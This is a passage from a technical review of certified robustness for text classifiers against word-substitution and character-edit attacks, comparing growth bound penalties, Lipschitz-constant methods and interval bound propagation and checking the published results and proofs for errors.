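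The tables below show the main results as percent accuracy on unmodified test data ("clean") and under each attack, with one column for each kind of training. ATFL and ASCC are forms of adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs.

IMDB:

| Network and test | Standard | IBP | ATFL | ASCC | GBM | S-GBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, clean | 89.7 | 81.7 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 90.2 | 79.4 |
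| CNN, PWWS | 0.6 | 75.9 | 63.6 | 74.0 | 76.3 | 80.3 |
| CNN, GA | 2.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 75.5 | 76.6 | 83.0 |
| CNN, PSO | 1.4 | 75.9 | 64.7 | 74.5 | 84.3 | 92.3 |
| BiLSTM, clean | 89.1 | 77.6 | 85.1 | 84.3 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| BiLSTM, PWWS | 0.2 | 67.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 76.8 | 86.1 |
| BiLSTM, GA | 1.6 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 85.6 |
| BiLSTM, PSO | 0.3 | 67.6 | 74.0 | 75.5 | 84.3 | 92.4 |

Yahoo! Answers:

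| Network and test | Standard | IBP | ATFL | ASCC | GBM | S-GBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, clean | 72.6 | 63.1 | 72.5 | 69.0 | 72.8 | 63.3 |
| CNN, PWWS | 6.8 | 54.9 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 66.2 | 88.6 |
| CNN, GA | 7.2 | 54.9 | 63.1 | 59.6 | 66.1 | 89.0 |
| CNN, PSO | 4.9 | 54.8 | 62.5 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 90.7 |
| BiLSTM, clean | 74.7 | 54.3 | 73.6 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 66.4 |
| BiLSTM, PWWS | 12.2 | 47.3 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 67.0 | 88.0 |
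| BiLSTM, GA | 9.6 | 47.6 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 67.0 | 87.5 |
| BiLSTM, PSO | 6.5 | 47.0 | 60.3 | 61.9 | 68.6 | 89.8 |

Bouri and Saoud also trained S4 on IMDB, where the GBM penalty was less effective. Accuracy was 49.4% under PWWS, 42.6% under PSO and 52.6% under TextFooler, another word-substitution attack. With standard training, S4 has a clean accuracy of 88.1%.

Their highest score comes from an experiment with BERT, a pretrained language model whose vector for each word depends on the surrounding text. On 500 IMDB reviews, GBM kept 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 84.4% for the best earlier defence in their table and 10.3% for BERT without a defence. BERT is a frozen embedding layer in this experiment, and the penalty applies only to the classifier on top. Replacing one word can change the vectors that BERT computes for all the others, and $M$ doesn't limit that change. The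 result therefore shows resistance to TextFooler, but the bound doesn't guarantee robustness to word substitutions. The table also omits frozen BERT with the same classifier and no penalty, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed.

### The "certified" figures are attack results

The "certified" 84.3% and 90.7% are accuracies under PSO, as the claimed leads confirm. Bouri and Saoud put GBM about 16.7 points above IBP on IMDB, which is the difference between the two BiLSTM scores under PSO ($84.3 - 67.6 = 16.7$). Bouri and colleagues put S-GBT 23.4 points above GBM on Yahoo, which is the difference between the CNN scores under PSO ($90.7 - 67.3 = 23.4$). Neither paper reports a certified accuracy for any network.

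Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under any attack on the same set. PWWS lowers the same BiLSTM's accuracy to 76.8%, so if all the attacks used the same substitutions, the tables alone would rule out 84.3% as a certified accuracy. The certified accuracy could then be at most 76.8%, and it could be zero.

### Two different denominators

In ten of the twelve S-GBT cases, the network is more accurate under attack than on unmodified text, which is odd. On Yahoo, the CNN classifies 63.3% of clean questions correctly but supposedly 90.7% of attacked ones.

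This is possible because Bouri and colleagues attack only samples that the network already classifies correctly. Bouri and Saoud describe 1,000 randomly sampled test instances. If they count samples that the network misclassified before any attack as failures, their scores refer to all test inputs, so the two papers' scores measure different things.

We can put S-GBT's attack scores on the same scale by multiplying them by its clean accuracy. For example, the CNN on Yahoo gets $0.633 \times 88.6\% = 56.1\%$ under PWWS. The table below compares the results with GBM's published scores.

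| Dataset and network | PWWS: S-GBT | PWWS: GBM | GA: S-GBT | GA: GBM | PSO: S-GBT | PSO: GBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 63.8 | 76.3 | 65.9 | 76.6 | 73.3 | 84.3 |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 76.1 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 77.8 | 81.7 | 84.3 |
| Yahoo, CNN | 56.1 | 66.2 | 56.3 | 66.1 | 57.4 | 67.3 |
| Yahoo, BiLSTM | 58.4 | 67.0 | 58.1 | 67.0 | 59.6 | 68.6 |

S-GBT is now behind GBM in all twelve cases. A score near 80% on 1,000 samples has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gaps of 0.7 to 2.6 points for the BiLSTM on IMDB could be sampling noise, but the gaps of 8.6 to 12.5 points elsewhere are too large for that.

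Lower clean accuracy explains most but not all of the deficit. We can also compute the share of each network's correct predictions that remain correct under attack. For the CNN on Yahoo under PWWS, this share is $66.2/72.8$, or 90.9%, with GBM and 88.6% with S-GBT. GBM is ahead in eleven of the twelve cases by this measure too.

The published S-GBT scores are also inconsistent. The printed gains over GBM for the CNN under PWWS are 5.7 points on IMDB and 15.8 on Yahoo, but the table's own scores give 4.0 and 22.4. Both printed gains would fit an S-GBT score of 82.0. The paper's text reports 82.0% on IMDB for the BiLSTM and 86.1% for the CNN, but the table lists 86.1% for the BiLSTM. If the CNN's score were 82.0, it would convert to 65.1% on IMDB and 51.9% on Yahoo, still below GBM.

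### Testing the assumption with the baseline scores

The comparison assumes that GBM's scores count misclassified samples as failures. If they also cover only samples classified correctly beforehand, GBM's 66.2% on Yahoo becomes 48.2%, below S-GBT's 56.1%.

The two growth bound papers report identical scores for standard training and earlier defences. All 80 of these baseline numbers also match those published earlier in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022), which neither paper cites. Yang and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly sampled test texts per dataset, and none of their scores under attack exceeds the corresponding clean accuracy.

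Yang and colleagues' IBP result gives a stronger check. If the CNN's score of 75.9% on IMDB covered only reviews it classified correctly before the attack, its accuracy under attack on all reviews would be $0.817 \times 75.9\%$, or 62.0%. But Jia and colleagues, who developed this training method, proved robustness for 74.2% of their 1,000 IMDB reviews, and their model still classified 75.0% correctly under attack. The CNN's 75.9% fits those figures only if it covers all reviews.

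So the baseline scores very probably count misclassified samples as failures. The evidence is weaker for GBM's own scores. Bouri and Saoud give the same description as Yang and colleagues, and all twelve of their attack scores are below clean accuracy, but that could also happen with a different denominator. Either way, Bouri and colleagues' table clearly compares S-GBT's survival rates with baseline scores that have a different denominator.

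### Did the attacks use the same synonyms?

A second doubt concerns GBM's lead over earlier defences, because of where the baselines come from. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 8 replacements per word, within a fixed distance in one set of embeddings. Bouri and Saoud state the same limits for ordinary GloVe embeddings, but they also say each attack draws on its own source, such as WordNet or HowNet.

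The scores suggest that GBM and the baselines were tested differently. For the baselines, PSO is about as damaging as PWWS, and accuracy is never more than 1.8 points higher under PSO than under PWWS. For GBM on IMDB, accuracy is 8.0 points higher under PSO for the CNN and 7.5 points higher for the BiLSTM. A PSO attack with fewer useful replacements would produce this pattern, but the papers don't give enough detail to confirm it.

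GBM's largest gains are also under PSO. On IMDB, it beats the best baseline by 8.4 and 8.8 points under PSO, but by only 0.4 to 2.6 points under PWWS and GA, and these smaller gains could be sampling noise. Its gains on Yahoo vary less, from 3.0 to 6.7 points.

Both growth bound papers also leave out the row for Yang and colleagues' own method, fast triplet metric learning (FTML). FTML trains the embeddings to move synonyms closer together and keep other words apart. The figures below are accuracies under PWWS, with clean accuracy in brackets.

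| Dataset and network | FTML | GBM |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 81.1 (88.1) | 76.3 (90.2) |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 79.0 (87.2) | 76.8 (89.6) |
| Yahoo, CNN | 65.1 (69.4) | 66.2 (72.8) |
| Yahoo, BiLSTM | 67.8 (71.4) | 67.0 (73.0) |

Across the three attacks, FTML does better in six of the twelve cases and GBM in the other six, including all four under PSO. GBM has higher clean accuracy throughout. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, FTML takes about one minute per epoch to train the LSTM on IMDB, the same as standard training.

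### The loss of clean accuracy

Bouri and colleagues call S-GBT's clean accuracy competitive. This is fair for the BiLSTM on IMDB, where S-GBT reaches 88.4% compared with GBM's 89.6%. Accuracy drops more for the BiLSTM on Yahoo, from 73.0% to 66.4%, and for the CNN, from 90.2% to 79.4% on IMDB and from 72.8% to 63.3% on Yahoo.

On IMDB, the CNN trained with S-GBT has the lowest clean accuracy of any defence in the table. IBP has a clean accuracy of 81.7%, and it also does better than S-GBT under all three attacks once we convert S-GBT's scores. The S-GBT network therefore appears to be worse, both on clean inputs and under attack, than one trained with IBP, which can provide certificates.

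We can't attribute this loss to the curvature penalty alone. The GBM rows in the 2026 paper repeat the 2025 results, and the 2025 equations use ReLU, whereas the S-GBT network uses tanh. The main table doesn't include a tanh network trained with only the first penalty, which would separate the effects of the two changes.

### What the experiments support

Both penalties appear to make networks much more resistant to these attacks than standard training does. Under PWWS, the BiLSTM on IMDB rises from 0.2% to 76.8% with GBM, and to 76.1% with S-GBT after conversion. A difference in the synonym lists could explain part of these gains, but probably not most.

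Frozen embeddings don't explain it either. Bouri and Saoud keep the word vectors fixed, whereas Yang and colleagues' standard networks adjusted them during training. But Yang and colleagues also trained an undefended LSTM on frozen GloVe vectors, and it kept only 1.9% accuracy under PWWS.

GBM achieves this resistance with little computation and keeps clean accuracy within two points of standard training. The evidence that it beats the best earlier defences is much weaker, and the published results do not show that adding S-GBT improves on GBM alone.

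### A checklist for claims of certified accuracy

1. **Look for a proof for each input.** It must cover every step from the changed words to the margin. A bound that appears only in the training loss doesn't certify anything.
2. **Find the claimed number in the results table.** If it stands in a column named after an attack, it is an accuracy under attack.
3. **Check the denominator.** Certified accuracy counts all test inputs, including those that the network misclassifies. An attack score above clean accuracy usually means that the evaluation left them out.
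4. **Compare the claim with the lowest attack score.** On the same inputs and substitutions, certified accuracy can't be higher.
5. **Compare the synonym lists.** The certificate, the attacks and the baselines should all use the same one. Check also whether the defence saw the list in training. Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, point out that defenders often can't know an attacker's candidates.
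6. **Trace the baseline rows to their source.** See whether the original tests match the new ones, and whether the source contains a stronger method that the new table omits.
7. **Read the clean accuracy and the sample size next to the claim.** With 1,000 samples, a lead of one or two points may be noise.

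## Comparing the bounds with Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant for the whole network can certify a sentence with a single division, as long as the constant is sound.

### From a constant to a certified radius

Let $L_j$ be a Lipschitz constant of the margin over rival class $j$. If the input moves a distance $d$, this margin falls by at most $L_j d$. No rival can overtake the predicted class $y$ while $d$ is smaller than

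$$r = \min_{j \ne y} \frac{m_j(x)}{L_j},$$

which is the certified radius. Suppose the margins over two rivals are 0.8 and 1.5, with constants 2 and 5. The ratios are 0.4 and 0.3, so the radius is 0.3, and the rival with the larger margin determines it. If we only have a Euclidean constant $L$ for the whole vector of scores, we can use $\sqrt2 L$ for every margin, because a margin is the difference between two scores.

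For text, we also need to know how far a substitution moves the input. *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* (Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau, 2023) shows that replacing $s$ words moves the concatenated word vectors by at most $\sqrt{s}$ times the largest distance between a word and its replacement. Under Bouri and Saoud's limit of 0.5 per synonym, one replacement can move the sentence by up to 0.5 and twenty can move it by up to 2.24, so a radius of 0.3 doesn't cover either case.

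### Multiplying the layer norms

The easiest Lipschitz constant to compute is the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never have a slope above 1, so they don't increase this product. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls it the trivial bound. It is calculated as if every layer received its input in the direction that the layer stretches most, but the previous layer may never produce such an input.

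The small network $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two layers have weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, each with norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms is 2.

Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that finding the exact constant is NP-hard. They also proposed SeqLip, a refinement of the product that sometimes lowered it by a factor of up to 8. For AlexNet, an image classifier, their bounds remained extremely large, and they left open whether the true constant is also large. SeqLip is unsafe for certificates because the greedy algorithm that computes it can return a number below the true constant.

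### Semidefinite programming

That warning about the greedy algorithm comes from Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, who introduced the method LipSDP. It replaces each activation function with a limit on its slope. If a neuron's input changes by $u_i$ and its output by $v_i$, a slope between 0 and 1 implies $v_i(u_i - v_i) \ge 0$. For a network with one hidden layer, weights $W^0$ and $W^1$ and an input change $\delta$, so that $u = W^0\delta$, LipSDP looks for the smallest $\rho$ for which some non-negative numbers $\lambda_i$ satisfy

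$$\|W^1 v\|^2 - \rho\,\|\delta\|^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i v_i (u_i - v_i) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } \delta \text{ and } v.$$

In the real network the sum is never negative, so $\|W^1 v\|^2 \le \rho\|\delta\|^2$ and $\sqrt\rho$ is a Lipschitz constant. The condition holds exactly when a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue, which makes the search a semidefinite programme, a type of convex optimisation problem whose global minimum a solver can find. For $g$, setting both $\lambda_i$ to 1 gives $\rho = 1$, the exact answer.

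Fazlyab and colleagues describe versions ranging from one variable per layer to one for every pair of neurons. The pairwise version is meant to be the most accurate, but it is unsound. It assumes that the slope limits also apply to differences between neurons, so that two neurons whose inputs change equally must have equal output changes. In $g$ both neurons always receive the same input change. A check by hand shows that, with $\lambda_{12} = \tfrac12$ and the other variables at zero, their matrix condition holds for every positive $\rho$, which would make $g$ constant. The version with one variable per neuron doesn't have this problem. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses that version and notes that it differs from the original theorem.

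Fazlyab and colleagues argue that the pairwise bounds are accurate because they almost equal a lower limit on the true Lipschitz constant. But the pairwise condition can accept values that are too small, so this agreement doesn't establish that the bounds were valid.

LipSDP's other difficulty is cost, because its constraint covers all the layers at once. Several later methods break the constraint into smaller pieces:

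- Chordal-LipSDP exploits the many zeros in the matrix and, according to *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), gives exactly the same estimates as LipSDP.
- ECLipsE, which *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* describes, works through the network one layer at a time.
- Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, treat the layers as successive time steps of a dynamical system and solve for them recursively.

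*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the norm product.

### Constants for a small region

All these constants are global, meaning they hold for any two inputs, however far apart. A certificate for a sentence only needs a constant that holds near that sentence. For example, the function $g$ has a global constant of 1, but its constant is 0 for inputs between −3.5 and −2.5.

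Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, compute constants for a small box around an input. In a ReLU network, the matrix of derivatives is

$$J(x) = W_n\,\Delta_{n-1}(x)\,W_{n-1}\cdots\Delta_1(x)\,W_1,$$

where each $\Delta_i$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of the neurons in layer $i$. If a neuron's input keeps the same sign throughout the box, its slope is known to be 0 or 1. For the remaining neurons it can be anything from 0 to 1. Their method encloses the resulting products between linear functions and finds an upper limit on the largest absolute row sum of $J$, which is the constant when both input and output changes are measured by their largest coordinate.

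The largest row sum of a growth bound matrix on the same box is also a Lipschitz constant for the same norms. It can be larger than necessary because the matrix records the worst case for each entry separately. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the gradient is $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ wherever it exists, so its row sum is always 1. The smallest growth bound matrix is $(1,\ 1)$, with a row sum of 2. Linear functions can represent the two slopes as $d$ and $1-d$, and so recover the correct value of 1.

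Shi and colleagues say that exact local methods are limited to networks with up to tens of neurons. Their bounds, which use linear functions, extend to practical convolutional networks and are tighter than those of RecurJac, an earlier method that uses intervals.

A local constant gives a certificate only inside its box. If the box extends 0.3 from the input and the margin divided by the constant is 0.4, the certified radius is 0.3.

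### LSTM gates and max-pooling

An LSTM multiplies some of its values together, such as the forget gate and the old cell state. The slope of a product with respect to one factor equals the other factor, so the slope has no limit until we bound the factors. The norm product can handle these multiplications once we have ranges for the gates and the cell state. The two-by-two stability matrix of Terzi and colleagues, described earlier, is a calculation of this kind.

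The original LipSDP cannot handle gates because it requires each activation function to take a single number and have fixed limits on its slope. The three faster methods above do not add support for gate products either. Shi and colleagues develop their method for ReLU networks and say that it extends to other architectures. For an LSTM, it would need linear bounds on both the gate products and their derivatives.

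Max-pooling is easier, because it has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and so doesn't change the norm product. The original LipSDP doesn't cover pooling, because a maximum depends on several numbers, but Pauli and colleagues include nonlinear pooling layers. In the local method, a maximum can be rewritten with ReLUs, as in $\max(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$.

The norm product is still loose for a convolutional text classifier, because it bounds the combined response of all the windows, while max-pooling keeps only one. For a filter with three weights of 1 and a 20-word sentence with one-dimensional embeddings, the convolution has a spectral norm of just under 3. A single window has a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$, which is also the exact constant of the pooled output. The growth bound matrix gives an even looser bound, with a spectral norm of $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$.

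Even the exact constant gives a much looser bound than necessary if every word can change. If each of 256 words moves by up to 0.5, the whole sentence moves by up to 8, and the constant limits the change in the pooled output to $1.73 \times 8 = 13.9$. But the three words in any one window move by a combined distance of at most 0.87, which limits the change to 1.5.

### Where the matrix wins and where it loses

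Synonyms may differ mostly in coordinates that barely affect the classifier's output. Let $F(p,q) = \tanh(5p + 0.2q)$, where $p$ measures sentiment and $q$ formality, and suppose the listed synonyms change $p$ by at most 0.02 and $q$ by at most 0.4. The growth bound matrix is $(5,\ 0.2)$, which limits the change in $F$ to $0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18$. The Euclidean Lipschitz constant is about 5.0 and the input moves by up to about 0.40, which gives a limit of about 2.0. If $F$ is the margin and equals 0.5 on the original sentence, only the matrix bound is small enough to certify the prediction.

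Most of this advantage disappears if we measure distance differently. Fazlyab and colleagues note that LipSDP can use norms that weight the coordinates. If we multiply changes in $p$ by 5 and changes in $q$ by 0.2 before taking the Euclidean length, the constant becomes $\sqrt2$, the largest input change becomes 0.128, and the cap falls to 0.181. Choosing the weights requires some knowledge of the sensitivities, which the matrix provides.

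The matrix loses when positive and negative weights cancel across layers. Consider a network whose layers all have the weight matrix

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with tanh between them. $R$ preserves the length of every vector, so its spectral norm is 1 and the norm product is 1 at any depth. To bound the network layer by layer, a growth bound matrix uses the absolute values $|R|$, which have a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$. If both inputs change by 0.1, the caps on one output are as follows.

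| Layers | Cap from the Lipschitz constant | Cap from multiplying growth bound matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 102 |

Wider layers can make this much worse, and an LSTM certificate composed from growth bound matrices has this weakness at every word.

### Counting changed words

The constants so far use distances between vectors. For text, one can instead count the changed words and bound how far the text's vector moves per changed word. Catellier and colleagues do this for texts of equal length, using the Hamming distance, the number of positions where two texts differ. Their bounds allow any dictionary word as a replacement, including an antonym.

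A TF-IDF vector has one entry per dictionary word. Each entry is the word's share of the text multiplied by a weight $v$ that is larger for words found in fewer documents. Catellier and colleagues show that changing $s$ of the text's $T$ words moves the vector by at most $4\,m_{\max}v_{\max}\,s/T$, where $m_{\max}$ is the number of times the most frequent word occurs in the text and $v_{\max}$ is the largest weight.

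Counting the word changes directly gives a tighter constant. Each replacement lowers one word's count by 1 and raises another's by 1, so it moves the vector by at most $\sqrt2\,v_{\max}/T$, and $s$ replacements move it by at most $\sqrt2\,v_{\max}\,s/T$. Suppose five words change in a 200-word review, the largest weight is 7, the most frequent word occurs ten times, and the classifier's margin is a linear function whose weights have length 3. The margin can then change by at most 0.74 according to the direct count, compared with 21 according to the published constant.

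Common implementations also rescale the TF-IDF vector to length 1. The bound then grows with $\sqrt{s/T}$ instead of $s/T$ when the number of changes is small enough.

Doc2vec is harder to analyse because it has no explicit formula. It finds a text's vector by solving an optimisation problem for the vector that best helps to predict the text's words. Replacing words changes the problem, so Catellier and colleagues blend the old problem gradually into the new one and follow the solution with a differential equation. They prove that the vector moves by at most a constant times $s/T$ if $s/T$ is below a threshold. The constant and the threshold both depend on the trained weights, and they call this dependence the theorem's main limitation.

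They also replaced random words in IMDB reviews and recorded the largest movement over repeated trials. For rescaled TF-IDF and three forms of doc2vec, the movement varied with text length and the number of replacements as the theorems predict. These trials support the predicted rates but can't confirm the worst case.

None of these bounds covers an inserted or deleted word, because the Hamming distance requires texts of the same length.

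### Counting changed characters

The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) use it to certify convolutional classifiers that read text character by character. Their method, LipsLev, covers typing errors better than synonyms, because changing "now" to "not" takes one edit, while changing "film" to "movie" takes five.

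An insertion shifts every later character, so comparing texts position by position can count most of the text as changed. LipsLev therefore compares the sequences of vectors inside the network by their ERP distance. This is the smallest total difference over all alignments of the two sequences, where each unmatched vector adds its norm to the total. For one-hot encoded characters, it can be set up to equal the Levenshtein distance.

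The classifier adds up the responses of all its windows, with no max-pooling, before the final linear layer. For one convolutional layer, the proposed constant of the margin between classes $y$ and $j$ is

$$G_{yj} = \|w_y - w_j\|_r \Big(\sum_{l=1}^{q} \|K_l\|_p\Big) M(E).$$

$M(E)$ is the largest change that one edit can make to the embeddings, either the length of one character's vector or the distance between two. The matrix $K_l$ holds the filter weights for place $l$ in a window of $q$ characters, and the formula sums over $l$ because each character occupies every place once as the window slides past. The difference $w_y - w_j$ between the two classes' final weights converts the result into a change in margin, and the norms satisfy $1/p + 1/r = 1$. The certified radius is the margin divided by $G_{yj}$, rounded down, for the class $j$ that makes it smallest. With a margin of 2.7 and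 a constant of 1, the radius is two edits.

The formula is correct for replacements, but it can fail for insertions and deletions. The proof assumes that one alignment of the two texts is optimal for every place in the window, which isn't always true. A hand calculation gives a counterexample. It uses an alphabet of A and B, with embeddings 0.5 and −0.5, and a single filter with seven places, weighted 1 on the first and last and 0 on the rest. The text AB repeated ten times scores 10. Doubling its tenth letter lowers the score to 7, although the formula's bound on the change is 2. The insertion shifts one half of the text relative to the other, so windows that span the insertion pair letters that used to be a different distance apart.

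Counting the affected windows gives a constant that holds for a single layer and is at most $(q+1)/2$ times the published one. The published constant would be sound if the network used max-pooling and changes were measured by their largest coordinate.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested LipsLev on AG-News (news topics), SST-2 (short extracts from film reviews), Fake-News and IMDB. During training, they divided each layer by its Lipschitz constant so that the constant of the whole network was at most 1. The exhaustive check below runs the classifier on every text within one edit of the original, up to 85,686 for an AG-News text, and gives the exact robust accuracy. Each row uses the norm with which LipsLev certified the most texts at one edit.

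| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Exhaustive check, 1 edit | IBP, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 29.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 5.9% |

The Fake-News row covers only 50 texts. At one edit, LipsLev's figures never exceed the exact ones, so there is no sign that the error in the proof inflated them. But they remain unproven for insertions and deletions, and there is no exhaustive check at two edits to compare them with.

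The corrected constant would greatly weaken the certificates. On Fake-News, where the filters span ten characters, it can be 5.5 times larger than the uncorrected one. In a separate test on 1,000 Fake-News texts, LipsLev certified 88.9% at one edit and 15.8% at six. Only the texts certified at six edits are sure to keep a one-edit certificate under the corrected constant.

LipsLev's great advantage is speed. It takes 0.0097 seconds per AG-News text in the configuration above, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check and 32 for IBP, which here also has to run the first layers on every edited text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues claim a speedup of four to seven orders of magnitude, but the speedups in their own timings range from about 900 to 165,000 times, or three to five orders.

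The restriction on the constant also makes the classifiers less accurate. On SST-2 validation data, networks trained without the restriction reached 86% to 89% accuracy and restricted networks reached 63% to 67%, while always guessing the same class would score 55.7%. Penalising the constant in the loss, as the growth bound papers penalise $M$, worked no better. With weak penalties, the networks were accurate but almost none of the texts were certified. Strong penalties produced networks that almost always guessed the same class. One of these had a certified accuracy of 55.7%, far above the 7.3% of the corresponding restricted network, because a classifier whose output never changes is perfectly robust.

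### Are Lipschitz certificates limited in principle?

Losses of accuracy like these suggest that a small Lipschitz constant may be incompatible with good classification. But Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, show that classifiers with strong Lipschitz guarantees exist, and they attribute the limitations to the methods for computing the constant.

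Such classifiers exist whenever every input of class A is at least $2r$ away from every input of class B. One example scores an input by subtracting its distance to the nearest A from its distance to the nearest B and halving the result. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and is at least $r$ on every A and at most $-r$ on every B, so all of these inputs have a certified radius of at least $r$.

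The norm product can overstate such a function's sensitivity. The absolute value $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The two layers each have norm $\sqrt2$, so their product is 2, and rescaling the weights can't lower it. A network trained to keep its norm product at 1 therefore can't represent $|x|$ in this way. The product is too large because it doesn't account for ReLU discarding one of the two signals at every input.

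*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) replaces ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders the values, so no signal disappears. To compute $|x|$, the first layer outputs $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$, sorting puts the larger one first, and the second layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by $\sqrt2$. Both layers now have norm 1, and the output is exactly $|x|$. The paper proves that GroupSort networks whose weight matrices preserve length can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 as closely as desired. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar result for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input.

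These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. LipsLev still uses ReLU, and its clean and certified accuracy both fall as layers are added. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suspect that the training signal weakens as it passes back through the layers, and they leave open how to prevent this when distance is measured in edits.

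## Verifying by bound propagation and by randomised smoothing

A Lipschitz constant or a growth bound matrix limits how far a network's output can move from its value on the original sentence. Bound propagation instead bounds the values themselves. It starts from the ranges of the word vectors and computes a range for the result of each operation in turn, ending with the class scores. The sentence is certified if the lowest possible margin over every rival class is positive.

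### Intervals through an LSTM cell

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies the interval arithmetic rules described earlier to every operation in the network. Jia and colleagues extended it to products, which LSTM gates require.

In this example, the LSTM cell's hidden and cell states are single numbers, and its biases are zero. All its weights are 1, except in the forget gate, where they are −1. The previous hidden state is 0, the previous cell state is 1, and the embeddings of the permitted words range from 0 to 1. The limits below follow from those rules.

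| Quantity | IBP limits | True range |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output gates | 0.500 to 0.731 | the same |
| Forget gate | 0.269 to 0.500 | the same |
| Candidate content | 0 to 0.762 | the same |
| Cell state | 0.269 to 1.057 | 0.500 to 0.826 |
| Hidden state | 0.131 to 0.573 | 0.231 to 0.496 |

The gates' ranges are exact, but IBP introduces error when it combines them, because its lower limit for the cell state pairs a forget gate of 0.269, which only the word at 1 produces, with a candidate of 0, which only the word at 0 produces.

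Now let the next word be fixed, with embedding 0. The true range of the hidden state shrinks to a width of 0.146, but IBP gives a width of 0.346. Its interval was 1.7 times the true width after the first word and is 2.4 times the true width after the second, although the second word added no uncertainty. *STR-Cert* (2024), which certifies systems that read text in images, describes the same loss of precision, which compounds with depth when verifiers unroll an LSTM into a very deep network. As perturbations grew in its tests, the certified share fell more steeply for LSTM-based readers than for one that predicts all characters in parallel.

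### Training a network to suit its bounds

Jia and colleagues dealt with this looseness by training the network to have tight intervals. Their loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and IBP's upper bound on the loss under the worst substitutions. On IMDB, the weight on this bound eventually reaches 80%. Training starts with each box shrunk to the original word vector and gradually widens the boxes. With full-size boxes from the start, the LSTM's certified accuracy on development data fell from 62.5% to 43.7%.

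The results for their bidirectional LSTM, tested on the same number of IMDB reviews, follow the same pattern as the CNN results in the earlier table but are lower.

| Training of the LSTM | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising the worst-case bound | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| Normal training | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Adding randomly reworded copies | 0.0% | 33.0% |

A much simpler model that averages the word vectors, ignoring word order, reached a certified accuracy of 68.9%. Jia and colleagues suggest that the LSTM does worse because the bounds loosen along its long computation paths. For the trained LSTM, however, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack differ by only 17 reviews in 1,000, so the bounds are nearly tight. The lower accuracy seems to come from the restriction on the weights, since training has to find an LSTM for which intervals work.

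Certified training also lowers the CNN's accuracy on unmodified reviews from 89% to 81%. The model reaches only 86% on its training data, so it underfits. Each epoch takes two to four times as long as in normal training.

Jia and colleagues also delete every word missing from the embedding they draw synonyms from. An attacker can't replace those words, so a network could become certifiable by relying only on them. The certificates therefore apply to reviews with these words removed.

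The stability conditions discussed earlier limit how long any word can influence an LSTM's state, and IBP training might have had the same effect. Jia and colleagues tested this with an artificial task in which the network reads 3 to 10 words and classifies whether the first and last are equal. The certificate has to hold when all the words in between can change to any others in the vocabulary. An LSTM with 300 hidden units reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences.

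This is harder than it looks because the LSTM can't know which word will be the last, so it has to replace the previous word in memory with each new one without disturbing the first. The result shows that an LSTM can have tight intervals and still remember what it has read, at least over ten words. Getting this result took a larger LSTM than the IMDB experiments used, and 50 epochs of ordinary training before the bounds were added to the loss. A film review is far longer than ten words, and its evidence is spread over many words that the attacker can change.

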